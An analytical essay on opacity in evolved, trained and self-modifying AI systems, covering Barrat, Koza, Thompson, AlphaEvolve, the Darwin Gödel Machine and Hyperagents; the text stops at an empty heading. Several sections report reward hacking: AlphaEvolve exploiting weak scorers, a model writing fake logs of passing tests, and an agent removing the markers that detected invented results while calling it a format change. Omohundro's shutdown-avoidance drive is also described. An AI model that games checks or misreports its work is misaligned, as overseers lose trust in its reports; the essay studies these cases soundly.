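# Does Opacity in Self-Improving AI Undermine Accountability and Friendly Design?

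## The argument that opacity costs accountability and friendliness

In artificial intelligence (AI), opacity is the degree to which people cannot tell how a system produces its behaviour. A programmer who writes software line by line can in principle trace a result back to an instruction that somebody chose. Engineers make most present-day AI systems by setting up a process of training or selection, which adjusts a very large number of internal values until the results are good enough. The resulting program works, but the engineers cannot say how. One concern is that nobody may be able to answer for what such a system does, and another is that its builders may be unable to make sure that it acts for human benefit. Both concerns are greater when software can change itself, because what people learned about one version may not hold for the next.

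The documentary filmmaker James Barrat states these worries forcefully in *Our Final Invention* (2013), a work of journalism about the danger of machines more intelligent than people, based on interviews with AI researchers. Seth Baum, an acquaintance of Barrat's, praised the book's clarity in a 2013 review for Scientific American but counted only about half a chapter on what anyone could do about the danger. Barrat makes the argument about opacity in a few sentences, without setting out its premises one by one.

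### Barrat's passage

The passage, printed in a Daily Beast excerpt, comes from Barrat's account of meeting Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving software. They first discussed bad code, and Barrat cites a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that faulty programming cost the American economy more than $60 billion a year. Omohundro's remedy was software that monitors its own work, detects faults and repairs itself. "Self-aware" in the passage refers to this capacity, and the argument about opacity does not depend on consciousness.

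Barrat granted that such software did not yet exist, though simpler programs that modify themselves were already in wide use. He took his example from genetic programming, a technique that breeds programs by selection and random variation, and he described the resulting code as beyond anyone's understanding. Then comes the central sentence: "Every step toward inscrutability is a step away from accountability". The sentence goes on to count the hope of programming friendliness toward humans among the losses. With the lines around it, it yields five claims:

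1. Nobody understands the programs that selection or training produces.
2. Every increase in their opacity weakens accountability.
3. Every increase also weakens people's ability to program an AI system to be friendly.
4. Human-level AI will almost certainly have such programs at its core.
5. Unknowability may be unavoidable in self-aware, self-improving software.

Directly after the central sentence, Barrat conceded that scientists do not routinely lose control of black-box systems. This concession is as important as any of these claims, because it means he did not argue that an opaque system is an uncontrolled one. By his account, people were already running programs they could not explain, and could mostly redirect them or switch them off. He feared a later situation, in which opaque components sit at the centre of a general intelligence that can also rewrite itself. Since opacity alone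 had not made existing systems this dangerous, the added danger must come from the system's generality, its power or its ability to rewrite itself.

Barrat's confidence varies across the five claims. He describes the forecast about human-level AI as "almost certainly" true, but writes that unknowability "might" be unavoidable in self-improving software. He states the two claims about accountability and friendliness without any such qualifier, and the passage gives no separate argument for them. He has since extended his complaint to generative AI, writing in *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his later book *The Intelligence Explosion*, that even its designers cannot explain what happens inside it and that its unpredictability will intensify as AI approaches human level.

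In the same excerpt, Omohundro told Barrat that a person may understand the first version of a program that can rewrite itself, but that the program may then turn itself into something the person no longer understands. He called such systems "quite a bit more unpredictable" than familiar ones, and said that much of his company's work went into getting the benefits while avoiding the risks. A self-modifying program could therefore start out entirely readable and become opaque later, whereas evolved programs are hard to read from the start.

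Barrat made a stronger claim elsewhere in the book, in a passage that readers have posted among Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*. He applied the black-box label to artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that training adjusts, and wrote that nobody understands what happens between their input and their output. He asserted that nobody can ever predict what black-box tools will produce, and concluded that such tools can never be verifiably safe. Unlike the gradual loss described in the central sentence, the loss in this passage is absolute, and a single opaque component would be enough to cause it.

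### What the terms mean

Barrat defined a black box, much as engineers do, as a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner procedure they do not understand. He used "inscrutability" and "unknowability" almost interchangeably, but his argument needs to distinguish opacity that is merely difficult to remove from unknowability in the strict sense, which is opacity that no feasible inspection could remove. Barrat called evolved programs unknowable because people do not understand them. That shows the programs are opaque, but it leaves open whether anyone could come to understand them with enough effort.

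Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, draws this line more exactly, starting from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain some other step or the final output. On this definition, opacity is always relative to a person and a time. Zednik gives the example of a system that a bank uses to assess loan risk. The engineer who built it, the teller who types in the applicant's details, the applicant and the regulator each need to know different things about it, so it can be clear enough to one of them and opaque to another.

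Humphreys also defined an "essential" opacity, where it is impossible for a person to know the relevant elements. Zednik stresses that this impossibility is practical and depends on the person's time, money and computing power, so better analytical tools can make more of a system knowable. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of the reasons for a decision. In "shallow" opacity, the people subject to the decision don't know the reasons, but the institution could find them out if it wished. In "standard" opacity, the experts don't know them either. "Deep" opacity remains despite the experts' best efforts, and it comes closest to the unknowability that Barrat's claim about self-improving software requires.

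Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. That conduct may include building the system, testing it or choosing to rely on it. Müller makes the related point that a person who asks why a bank refused a credit card usually wants a justification, which a list of causes inside the computer would not supply.

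The term "friendliness" comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used "Friendly" for a benevolent AI and set out to describe the design that would produce one. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, applies the word to an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity. A self-improving AI must also stay friendly, so that it still acts reliably for human benefit after it has changed itself. This is more demanding than having behaved well so far, and Yudkowsky, too, distrusted opaque methods for achieving it.

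### Four things a person may not know

"Nobody understands the system" can mean at least four things. People may not know how the system works, what it will do next, why it did a particular thing, or what it aims at. Barrat switches between these meanings without saying so, though one can be true when another is not.

Doctors can use trials to predict a medicine's effects even when nobody knows how it works. Researchers give the drug to one group of patients and a placebo to another, then count how many in each group recover and how many suffer side effects. A doctor can use the results to estimate, within a margin of error, what share of similar patients the drug will help. She still cannot say why a particular patient got better, since that patient might have recovered without treatment. She does not have to consider the drug's aims, because it has none. Her predictions are more reliable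 for groups than for individuals, and they apply to the compound that the researchers tested. If the drug could alter its own composition after approval, the old trial would be weak evidence about the new substance.

Machine learning often leaves people in a similar position. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2018) call its product "naked prediction", which people can get whether or not it also follows from a model they can interpret. The Berkman Klein Center's *Learn from machine learning* (2021) summarizes David Weinberger's view that the world itself may be predictable without being understandable.

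A person can also know a system's mechanism and aim without being able to predict its particular actions. The author of a conventional chess program, for example, may know every line of its code and know that it selects moves in order to win, yet be unable to name its next move without running it.

Knowing a system's aims can help people predict its behavior even when they don't know how it works, as Omohundro had argued six years before Barrat's book. In the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asks whether people can be sure that systems will behave as intended after many generations of self-improvement. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) opens with the worry he later repeated to Barrat, that people who understand today's version of a system may not understand the improved one, and then tries to answer it.

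Omohundro's answer starts from wasteful preferences. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. A self-improving system has reason to remove such defects, and Omohundro cites a theorem that an agent without them must behave as a rational economic agent. Such an agent has a utility function, which scores possible futures, and a set of probabilities, which represents its beliefs. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An observer can therefore predict its behavior without reading its code, by working out which action has the highest expected utility. Omohundro argued that an agent with almost any goal can be expected to try to use resources efficiently, avoid being shut down, acquire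 more resources and find new ways of reaching its goal.

This kind of prediction is broad. It requires the system to be close to ideally rational, and more detailed forecasts also require the observer to know the utility function, which may be hidden in an opaque system. The argument still appears in Barrat's book, and another passage quoted on Goodreads credits Omohundro with showing that people can know "with some precision" how advanced AI systems will behave. This seems to conflict with the claim that nobody can ever predict black-box output. The two claims are compatible only if they concern different kinds of prediction, such as predictions of general tendencies and of individual outputs.

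The same distinction applies to "verifiably". Verification means showing, by proof or by test, that a system meets a stated specification. Being unable to predict individual outputs is a serious obstacle if verification requires a proof about every possible output. But if a measured failure rate is enough, as it is for the medicine, then not knowing how black-box tools work does not show that they can never be verifiably safe. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that tests cannot cover the situations that matter most, or that the system will have changed by the time it encounters them.

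### What "every step" would require

"Every step" is a universal claim that requires, among other things, a single scale along which the steps run. Burrell's 2016 analysis, summarised in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), traces opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical skill, and the mismatch between how machine-learning algorithms process information and how people reason. A change can reduce one of these and increase another. Suppose a bank replaces a secret scoring formula with a neural network and publishes the network in full. The bank is now less secretive, but the mismatch is much greater, so whether this is a step toward inscrutability depends on who is asking. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) adds that institutions can and should reduce opacity that comes from secrecy or poor documentation, whereas they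 need to manage opacity intrinsic to a complex model. Barrat's example points to the mismatch, and his claim is clearest if it concerns only that source.

Even on that one scale, the argument requires each step toward opacity to reduce accountability. Moving from a program that auditors can trace to one they can't may reduce it a great deal. It is less obvious that accountability falls further when a developer doubles the size of a network that was already impossible to follow. If most of the loss comes at a threshold, it is false that every step reduces accountability, even though opacity does real damage.

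The claim also has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, a more opaque system makes it harder to hold anyone accountable if everything else stays the same, including the records, tests and legal duties. On the stronger reading, accountability falls even after developers and lawmakers have responded with better records, more testing or stricter liability. Someone could accept the weaker reading and still think that accountability has improved while systems became harder to understand. Barrat's pessimism depends on the stronger reading, or on a reason to think the responses will always fall short.

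For the argument to hold, accountability must also depend on the particular knowledge that opacity takes away. It plainly does in some settings. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) predicts that opacity will remain one of the most serious difficulties for victims who must prove that an AI system caused their injury. But in other cases the relevant question may be why a company released a system after it failed a safety test, and a court can ask the company's managers about that without knowing what any part of the network computes.

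The friendliness argument likewise holds only if builders must be able to read a system's inner workings to give it good aims or check that it has them. If training could instil the right aims and testing could confirm them, a less readable system need not be less friendly. Builders would need this ability if a system with bad aims could pass every available test by behaving well until testing ended, because the evidence of its aims would then be in its inner workings. If the system modifies itself, builders would also need grounds for believing that the aims they confirmed in one version would survive in its successors.

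## How evolved and trained programs become hard to understand

Barrat's first claim, that nobody understands the programs that selection or training produces, rests mainly on one technique and one electronic circuit. In the excerpt printed by The Daily Beast, he says scientists can understand neither the finished code nor the process that led to it. But a program and the search that found it can differ in how hard they are to understand, as a very small search shows.

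### Breeding a formula

The technique Barrat describes is genetic programming, which the Stanford computer scientist John Koza pioneered in the 1980s. The engineer supplies ingredients, such as variables, numbers and arithmetic operations, and a fitness score that measures how close a program comes to solving the problem. The computer, rather than the engineer, then writes programs by combining the ingredients at random. Koza, Jones and colleagues describe starting with thousands of these programs in *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*.

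Suppose the engineer wants a formula equal to x² + x but gives the computer only four examples. When x is −1, 0, 1 and 2, the right answers are 0, 0, 2 and 6. The fitness score adds up the errors at these four points, so zero is perfect. The first generation might include these three programs:

| Program | Answers at −1, 0, 1, 2 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x × x | 1, 0, 1, 4 | 4 |
| x + 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
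| x − 1 | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 10 |

Selection discards x − 1 and keeps the other two as parents. Crossover then exchanges chunks between them. For example, replacing the second x in x × x with x + 1 produces the child x × (x + 1), which equals x² + x and has an error of zero. Mutation makes a random change to a single program, such as turning x + 1 into x + x. The computer scores the new generation and repeats the cycle until some program is good enough or time runs out. One of Koza's runs took 28.8 days on a cluster of 1,000 processors.

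Long runs seldom end with anything as neat as x × (x + 1). A formula with the same perfect score might look like this:

((x + 1) × (x + (x − x))) + ((x − x) × (x + 1))

A patient reader can simplify it by hand. Each x − x equals zero, so the first half becomes (x + 1) × x, and the second half becomes zero times (x + 1), which is zero. The whole expression therefore simplifies to x² + x. The evolved version uses 17 symbols, counting every x, 1 and operation, while the compact version uses five.

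The extra parts survive because the score counts only errors. In the second half, mutation could turn x + 1 into x + 50 without changing any answers, because the formula multiplies it by x − x, which is zero. But if mutation turned the x − x into x − 1, the whole second half would start to affect the answers. A reader has to work through the surrounding parts to tell whether a part has any effect, which is hard in a program thousands of symbols long. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on this problem. She wrote in 1998 that evolved programs often surround a working core with many irrelevant components, and that finding the core by hand usually takes a lot of work and is sometimes almost impossible.

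The work can be worth doing, because a perfect score says little about cases outside the test. Here is another formula with no error at any of the four points:

x² + x + ((x + 1) × x × (x − 1) × (x − 2))

At each test point, one of the four factors in the added part is zero, so the whole added part is zero. At x = 3, the formula gives 36, but the right answer is 12. This formula and the correct one get the same fitness score, but anyone who reads both can tell them apart. An engineer whose program is too long to read can't check it that way, so she has to choose her test points well.

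### Koza's circuits

To evolve electronics, Koza's group bred programs that each built a circuit. A program usually started with a single wire, then changed it and added components. Software then simulated the finished circuit and scored its behaviour. Barrat's example is a voltage-current conversion circuit, which produces a current that depends on its input voltage. He reports that it worked more accurately than a human design made to the same specification, but that "no one can describe how it works better" and that it appears to have redundant and even superfluous parts.

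The circuit has spare parts because Koza's group did not ask for a tidy design. It was one of six circuits with which the group re-created designs patented since 2000. Koza and colleagues explain that for all six they deliberately withheld even elementary knowledge of electronics, to show how much the method could do with little human help. They did not remove circuits that drew enormous amounts of current or had no connection to the incoming signal. They typically let the values of resistors and capacitors vary over about ten orders of magnitude, although practical work needs about three.

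To produce circuits that a manufacturer could use, the group penalised the worst circuits in later runs and let the programs insert standard combinations of components, such as current mirrors, which copy a current from one branch of a circuit to another. Engineers already know what a current mirror does, so a design built from such blocks should also be easier to understand. The opacity of the earlier circuits therefore resulted partly from how the researchers had set up the search.

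None of this explains why the voltage-current circuit was more accurate. Barrat may well be right that nobody had worked it out, but he claims that nobody can, and he names no one who tried to analyse the circuit and failed. The design is a list of ordinary components with known values, so a simulator can calculate the voltage at any point, and an engineer could remove one part at a time and see whether the accuracy suffers. This would be slow, but nothing Barrat reports suggests that it would fail.

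Another of the group's circuits had evolved into a design that engineers already understood. *Synthesis of a Crossover Filter*, a page on Koza's website, goes through the circuit part by part and matches it to an invention that the engineer Otto Zobel had patented decades earlier. Zobel's circuit divides a signal between two outputs, with a low-pass filter leading to one and a high-pass filter leading to the other.

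### Thompson's chip

A circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s is a better example for Barrat than the one he chose. It had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output steadily high for one and steadily low for the other. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose components an engineer can reconnect by loading new settings into its memory, and evolved the settings for a 10-by-10 corner of it. The computer loaded each candidate onto the chip, played half-second bursts of the two tones and scored the output. Thompson stresses in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) that the scores came from measurements on the real chip, with no simulation.

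Engineers normally give such a chip a clock, a regular pulse that keeps its components in step and lets people treat every signal as a 0 or a 1. Thompson provided none, so the evolved circuit could use any physical behavior of the silicon. The circuit had an almost perfect fitness score and was considerably smaller than a conventional design would have been. However, it performed worse on another chip of the same model, and heating or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies the circuit distinguished. Some cells had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet the output became less reliable when Thompson held those cells at a constant value.

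Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later analyzed the circuit, and their first findings made it more puzzling. It responded to the length of a single pulse, about 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. Within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, the cells that did most of the processing settled into a fixed state and stayed there until the pulse ended. Within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output correctly reflected the pulse's length. Nothing in the circuit seemed to have been active in the meantime, so it was unclear what could have kept track of the time.

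The researchers measured power consumption, which fell to its idle level during a pulse, confirming that the circuit was inactive. They also routed internal signals to the outside of the chip one at a time and saw no activity, although the probing sometimes stopped the circuit from working. They built a detector for pulses too brief to observe directly, and it found none. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips could distinguish the tones.

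Thompson and Layzell finally found a useful clue in the circuit's evolutionary history. After each pulse, the output of the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. They then saw similar oscillations inside the final circuit. One group of cells starts to oscillate differently after a long pulse than after a short one, and two other groups convert this difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie next to the signal paths and affect the signals' timing.

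It is still unknown which physical property of the chip preserves a trace of the pulse's length while the circuit is inactive. Thompson and Layzell guessed that a stray electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

Even so, they could assess whether the circuit might work for months and then suddenly go wrong, which is what matters most to anyone who wants to use it. Half-second tests cannot rule that out. Their analysis showed that every pulse returns the circuit to the same stable logic state, which gives a fault little chance to build up from one pulse to the next, so they concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. An engineer could rely on this conclusion without knowing how the timing works, though she would still have to test the circuit on her own chip and at the temperatures where she would use it.

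In a 2005 thesis on evolved circuits, Sekanina is more pessimistic, writing that evolution can produce a system that meets its specification, but that people generally do not understand how and why the system computes. That is a fair description of such a system when the search ends, but Thompson and Layzell's work shows how much two people with instruments can find out afterwards, even about a circuit that seemed impenetrable. The last step may now stay unexplained because Xilinx stopped making that family of chips and few people still have the hardware.

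### How training makes networks opaque

Training a neural network changes its weights, the numbers by which its units multiply the signals they receive. In the simplest case, one unit multiplies its input by one weight. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight starts at 2. The output is 4, so the squared error is 4. Calculus gives the slope of the squared error, which is how fast it changes as the weight changes. Here the slope is −8, so increasing the weight will reduce the error. The training program multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from the weight, which rises to 2.4. The output is now 4.8. After a few more rounds the weight is close to 3, which gives the right answer.

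Training a large network applies the same kind of arithmetic to billions of weights at once, over a vast number of examples. Each step is clear. With only one unit, the result is also clear, because a weight of 3 means the unit triples its input.

The meaning of a weight becomes harder to see when units depend on one another. Suppose an input x goes to two units, and the first multiplies it by 2 and the second by 1. The output is four times the first result minus five times the second. The network computes 8x − 5x, or 3x, but none of its weights is 3. A reader has to combine the weights to find out what it does.

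That shortcut does not work for practical networks. In one common design, each unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so the formula that the network computes depends on which units are on. With 100 such units, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, which is more than 10³⁰. For any one input, an engineer can note which units are on and write down the exact formula that produced the output. But the formula may have thousands of terms, and it holds only for inputs that switch on the same units. Even with every number in the network, she cannot explain why it rejected a loan applicant in terms that he would recognise.

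Engineers have complained for decades that neural networks are hard to understand. MIRI quotes Rodvold, who wrote in 1999 that developers learn little about why a network produces a certain result by inspecting its weights and connections, and Kurd, who wrote in 2005 that a network's behaviour is spread across its weights and links. They had in mind networks that were tiny by present standards, and researchers have since found ways to recover some of the structure in much larger ones.

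Training does not always make a program hard to understand. A decision tree can be produced by training, yet an auditor can follow its series of questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than a certain amount, one by one. Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in another passage that MIRI quotes, say this makes the tree much more transparent to a programmer than a complicated neural network. Size also matters. MIRI notes in its survey that 200 written rules may be easier to follow than a network of 200 nodes, but that it is an open question whether 100,000 rules would be easier to follow than 100,000 nodes. A person might understand every rule and have no idea how the rules will interact. So a program's form and size both affect its opacity, and knowing that it was trained is not enough to determine either one.

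### When a language model proposes the changes

Some recent systems combine a neural network with evolutionary search. Google DeepMind announced the best known of them, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Engineers give it a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. Language models, which are neural networks trained on text and code, read some earlier candidates and propose changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, stores the promising ones and uses them in later requests to the models. The cycle is much like Koza's, except that language models replace most of the random mutation and crossover.

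AlphaEvolve produces ordinary source code that people can read, although nobody can read the language models that propose it. It found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and Google says the rule recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. DeepMind's 2025 white paper on the system says that engineers preferred this rule to one learned by a neural network partly because people could interpret it, debug it and predict what it would do.

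Opacity can therefore arise in the finished product, in the search that found it, or in whatever proposed the changes. In genetic programming, a random-number generator proposes changes by following a few simple rules, so the proposer isn't opaque, but the resulting program may be hard to follow. Network training also makes its changes by a procedure that anyone can check, but it produces billions of weights. AlphaEvolve's proposer is opaque, though people can usually understand the programs it produces. Barrat's argument about accountability and friendliness mostly concerns the product, because that is what people use.

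His complaint about the search is easier to answer. A computer can save every generation and repeat the run exactly if it also stores the random numbers or, for AlphaEvolve, the models' replies. In the small example above, the record would show that x × (x + 1) came from crossing x × x with x + 1. It would not give a reason for the cross, because the computer made the exchange at random. The computer then kept the child because it scored well. The record contains no designer's reasoning, but people can still use it to investigate, as Thompson and Layzell did.

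The more completely people can check a program's proposals, the less its opacity matters. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard shortcut, from 1969, takes 49. The method is not intuitive, but a mathematician can expand the algebra and prove that it gives the right answer for every pair of matrices, without knowing how AlphaEvolve's language model came up with it.

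Errors are more likely to get through a partial check. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several, but it sometimes raised its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring program. For instance, when the program tested a condition only at separate points, AlphaEvolve could score well with a solution that met the condition at those points but not everywhere, like the false formula for x² + x.

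Koza's group had already described a similar problem with a much simpler proposer. If the score for an amplifier gives equal weight to amplification, distortion and bias, a plain wire scores very well immediately because it adds no distortion or bias, even though it amplifies nothing. A wire is easy to understand, and the fault lies entirely in the specification. Readable products make such failures easier to notice if someone reads the code, but they do not prevent them.

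Barrat's first claim is false as a general rule, since people do understand some evolved programs, but it is true of many when the search has just ended. None of his evidence shows that a program is unknowable in the strict sense. Long evolved formulas are laborious to explain, and the voltage-current circuit probably is too. Thompson's chip comes closest to being unknowable, because one physical effect is still unidentified. Large neural networks are the hardest case to judge. An engineer who has the weights can inspect every part of a network, but nobody has yet explained a large one completely.

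## What changes when a system modifies itself

Thompson and Layzell could keep studying their puzzling chip because its circuit did not change. Researchers can do the same with a large neural network as long as its weights stay fixed. But if a system makes lasting changes to its own code, weights, memory, tools or instructions, earlier findings about it may describe a version that is no longer running.

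Programs have long been able to modify themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI systems that use language models to carry out tasks, mentions just-in-time compilation, which rewrites parts of a program while it runs to make it faster. Engineers still know what such a program does, because the compiler follows fixed rules that keep the results the same. The systems in this section modify themselves in order to behave differently, and nobody specifies the new behaviour in advance. According to the same book, the more open-ended this process becomes, the harder it is to ensure that the system keeps improving rather than degenerating.

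How much a reviewer has to relearn depends on which part of the system changed. After a new instruction about the layout of answers, almost everything she knew about the system may still be true. A new rule for choosing training examples may have no effect until the next round of training, and then affect everything the system does.

### Policy, bias and update procedure

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-improving system into three parts. The policy carries out the task. For a coding agent, it may be a language model with its prompts, memory and tools. The inductive bias is the set of choices that shape how the policy learns, such as which examples it trains on and what the training rewards. The update procedure revises those choices.

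If h is the policy, B the bias and U the update procedure, one cycle of improvement looks like this, with a prime marking each new version:

h′ = A_B(h, E)

(B′, U′) = U(B, h′, F)

In the first line, a learning process A, governed by the current bias B, turns the old policy and some new experience E into a new policy. In the second, the update procedure U takes the bias, the new policy and feedback F on performance, and produces a new bias and a new version of itself. The process is recursive because U appears on both sides. In conventional machine learning, a person chooses B and keeps it fixed. Some automated methods revise B, but their designers fix the procedure for doing so.

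Pu and colleagues illustrate the differences with a coding agent that keeps submitting patches, or proposed changes to a program, without testing them. The agent could correct this habit in any of its three parts:

| Part that changes | Example | What a reviewer must recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A new prompt tells the agent to run tests before submitting | Results on new tasks, and whether the agent has become worse at anything else |
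| Inductive bias | A new rule selects more corrected examples of missed tests for training | The policy that comes out of a trial training run |
| Update procedure | The agent now compares several candidate selection rules, where it used to adjust one according to the number of failures | The policies that come out of whole trial cycles of improvement, and the checks on later changes |

All three changes are easy to read. The prompt acts on behaviour directly, so a reviewer can read it, run the agent and see whether the agent follows it. The selection rule acts only through the weights that later training produces, which the reviewer cannot read. The new update procedure is even less direct, since it affects the rules that affect the training. So a reviewer may understand every word of a change and still have to wait for several rounds of training to find out what it does.

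In these examples, people set the criteria for accepting a change, and the agent cannot alter them. If it could, a higher score might only mean that the test had become easier. Pu and colleagues therefore argue that when the update procedure changes, people must also reassess the evaluations and safeguards that apply to later changes. They extend this to the procedures for auditing a system and restoring an earlier version, because a system that can edit those may make itself harder to correct.

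Even a simple change to the policy needs to be tested more than once, because later versions will inherit it and combine it with other changes. For instance, Pu and colleagues note that as a system learns more skills, it may have more trouble retrieving the right one. A reviewer who approved each skill separately would miss this problem, because it comes from the accumulation of skills.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

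*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system that edits the code of a coding agent. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Practical systems can't produce such proofs, so Zhang and colleagues test each change. They also keep many variants, as in Darwinian evolution.

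The system starts with a single agent. At its centre is a frozen language model, meaning that its weights stay the same throughout the experiment. Python code around the model supplies its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. High scorers have a better chance and agents that already have many working offspring have a worse one, but no agent's chance is zero.
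2. A fixed procedure analyses the parent's test logs and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set, and the most promising agents face more tasks still.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

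Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, over about two weeks. The share of bugs that the best agent fixed rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Progress soon tapered off in a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. A run without the archive also did worse. At two points in the main run, an agent that scored lower than its parent was an ancestor of the best one.

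The language model never changed, so all the improvement was in the Python code. Much of it carried over when the researchers swapped in another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. People can read the code. For example, one change that many later agents inherited added a command that replaces a passage of text only if it occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise reports an error. A programmer can understand this change in a minute. She may not be able to explain why the language model does better with it, but the model was just as opaque before the agent modified itself.

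This is a much milder case than the one Omohundro described to Barrat, in which a program turns itself into something its maker no longer understands. But 80 rounds is a short run, and the safeguards included isolated computing environments and a narrow task. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex logic that people cannot interpret.

### What the lineage record revealed

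The archive is also a lineage record, because it links each agent to its parent and stores each code change and the scores that followed. It records no approvals, since the system tested and kept new agents without human approval. Even so, it helped the researchers with a problem that the scores had hidden.

The language model sometimes reported running a tool that it had not run. In one case it wrote, as ordinary text, a command for a set of tests, output showing that every test had passed, and an explanation of the results, but no tests had run. Sakana AI helped build the system, and its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, explains that such a fake log became part of the text the model worked from, so the agent went on as if its changes had passed.

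Zhang and colleagues then did a separate run to test whether the system could correct this fault. The agent's code already printed special markers whenever a tool really ran, and the scoring program counted any markers in the model's own text as imitation of a tool. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers. They also hid the scoring program from it, because they had found that it gamed the score more often when it could see how the scoring worked. Each agent attempted three tasks, and the highest possible score was 2.

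Two agents stood out over 150 rounds. One scored 1.67 legitimately, after its lineage had tried measures such as deleting reports of tool use when no tool had run. The other got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results, so the program detected none, although the model could still invent them.

Anyone who looked only at the scores would have picked the wrong agent. The researchers found the problem by reading the change itself, and Sakana AI credits the lineage record with letting them catch it quickly. But a comment in the new code describes the change as using a "structured format" in place of text markers, which a hurried reader could take for tidying up. A reader would have to know what the markers were for to see the problem.

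Evolved and trained programs also exploit weak tests, as AlphaEvolve did when it satisfied a condition only at the points where the scorer checked it. Such a program leaves the test intact, so people can improve the test and run it again. By contrast, the agent that removed the markers disabled part of the test. A system can do this only if it can edit part of the test, so a reviewer of a self-modifying system needs to know which parts of the test the system can edit.

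A lineage record saves the most work when the changes are in readable code. A reviewer who understood the parent can start with the few lines that differ, and engineers can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. The record helps less if a system retrains its own model. It would still show which training script ran and who started it, but comparing the old and new weights could produce a list of billions of altered numbers. Zhang and colleagues expect future versions to rewrite their training scripts and produce new models, but have not tried this because of the cost and complexity.

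### When the improver can be edited

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it picked parent agents or how it decided what to improve. It could still get better at improving itself, because writing a better agent is a coding task and the tests rewarded coding. Training most other skills would not have this effect. Learning to write better poems, for example, would not teach an agent to edit its own code.

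In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limit. They combined a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies agents, in a single program that the meta agent can edit. The meta agent can therefore rewrite its own instructions for making improvements. Both agents were deliberately simple at the start. The task agent made one call to a language model. The meta agent received the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds remaining, and was instructed to change any part of the code.

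The new system gained about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed it specifically for coding. It also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots. In the process, it added lasting memory and performance tracking to its own improvement procedure. The researchers then took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and tested them in a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents still produced better task agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. In Pu and colleagues' terms, this is evidence that a change to the update procedure helped with later updates.

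A reviewer of this system has more to recheck, because the code that writes the next change may itself be new. Later versions can also inherit faults. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which Hyperagents learned a flaw from a contaminated benchmark, and the flaw persisted in later versions even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

Even here, much of the setup was beyond the system's control. The language models were frozen, and the researchers set the tasks, the evaluation method and, in the main experiments, how the system selected parents. These fixed parts gave people something stable to compare each version against. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

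Other systems leave less time for a comparison. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. A reviewer who wanted to approve each new tool before the agent used it would have to interrupt the work.

### AI-written code at Anthropic

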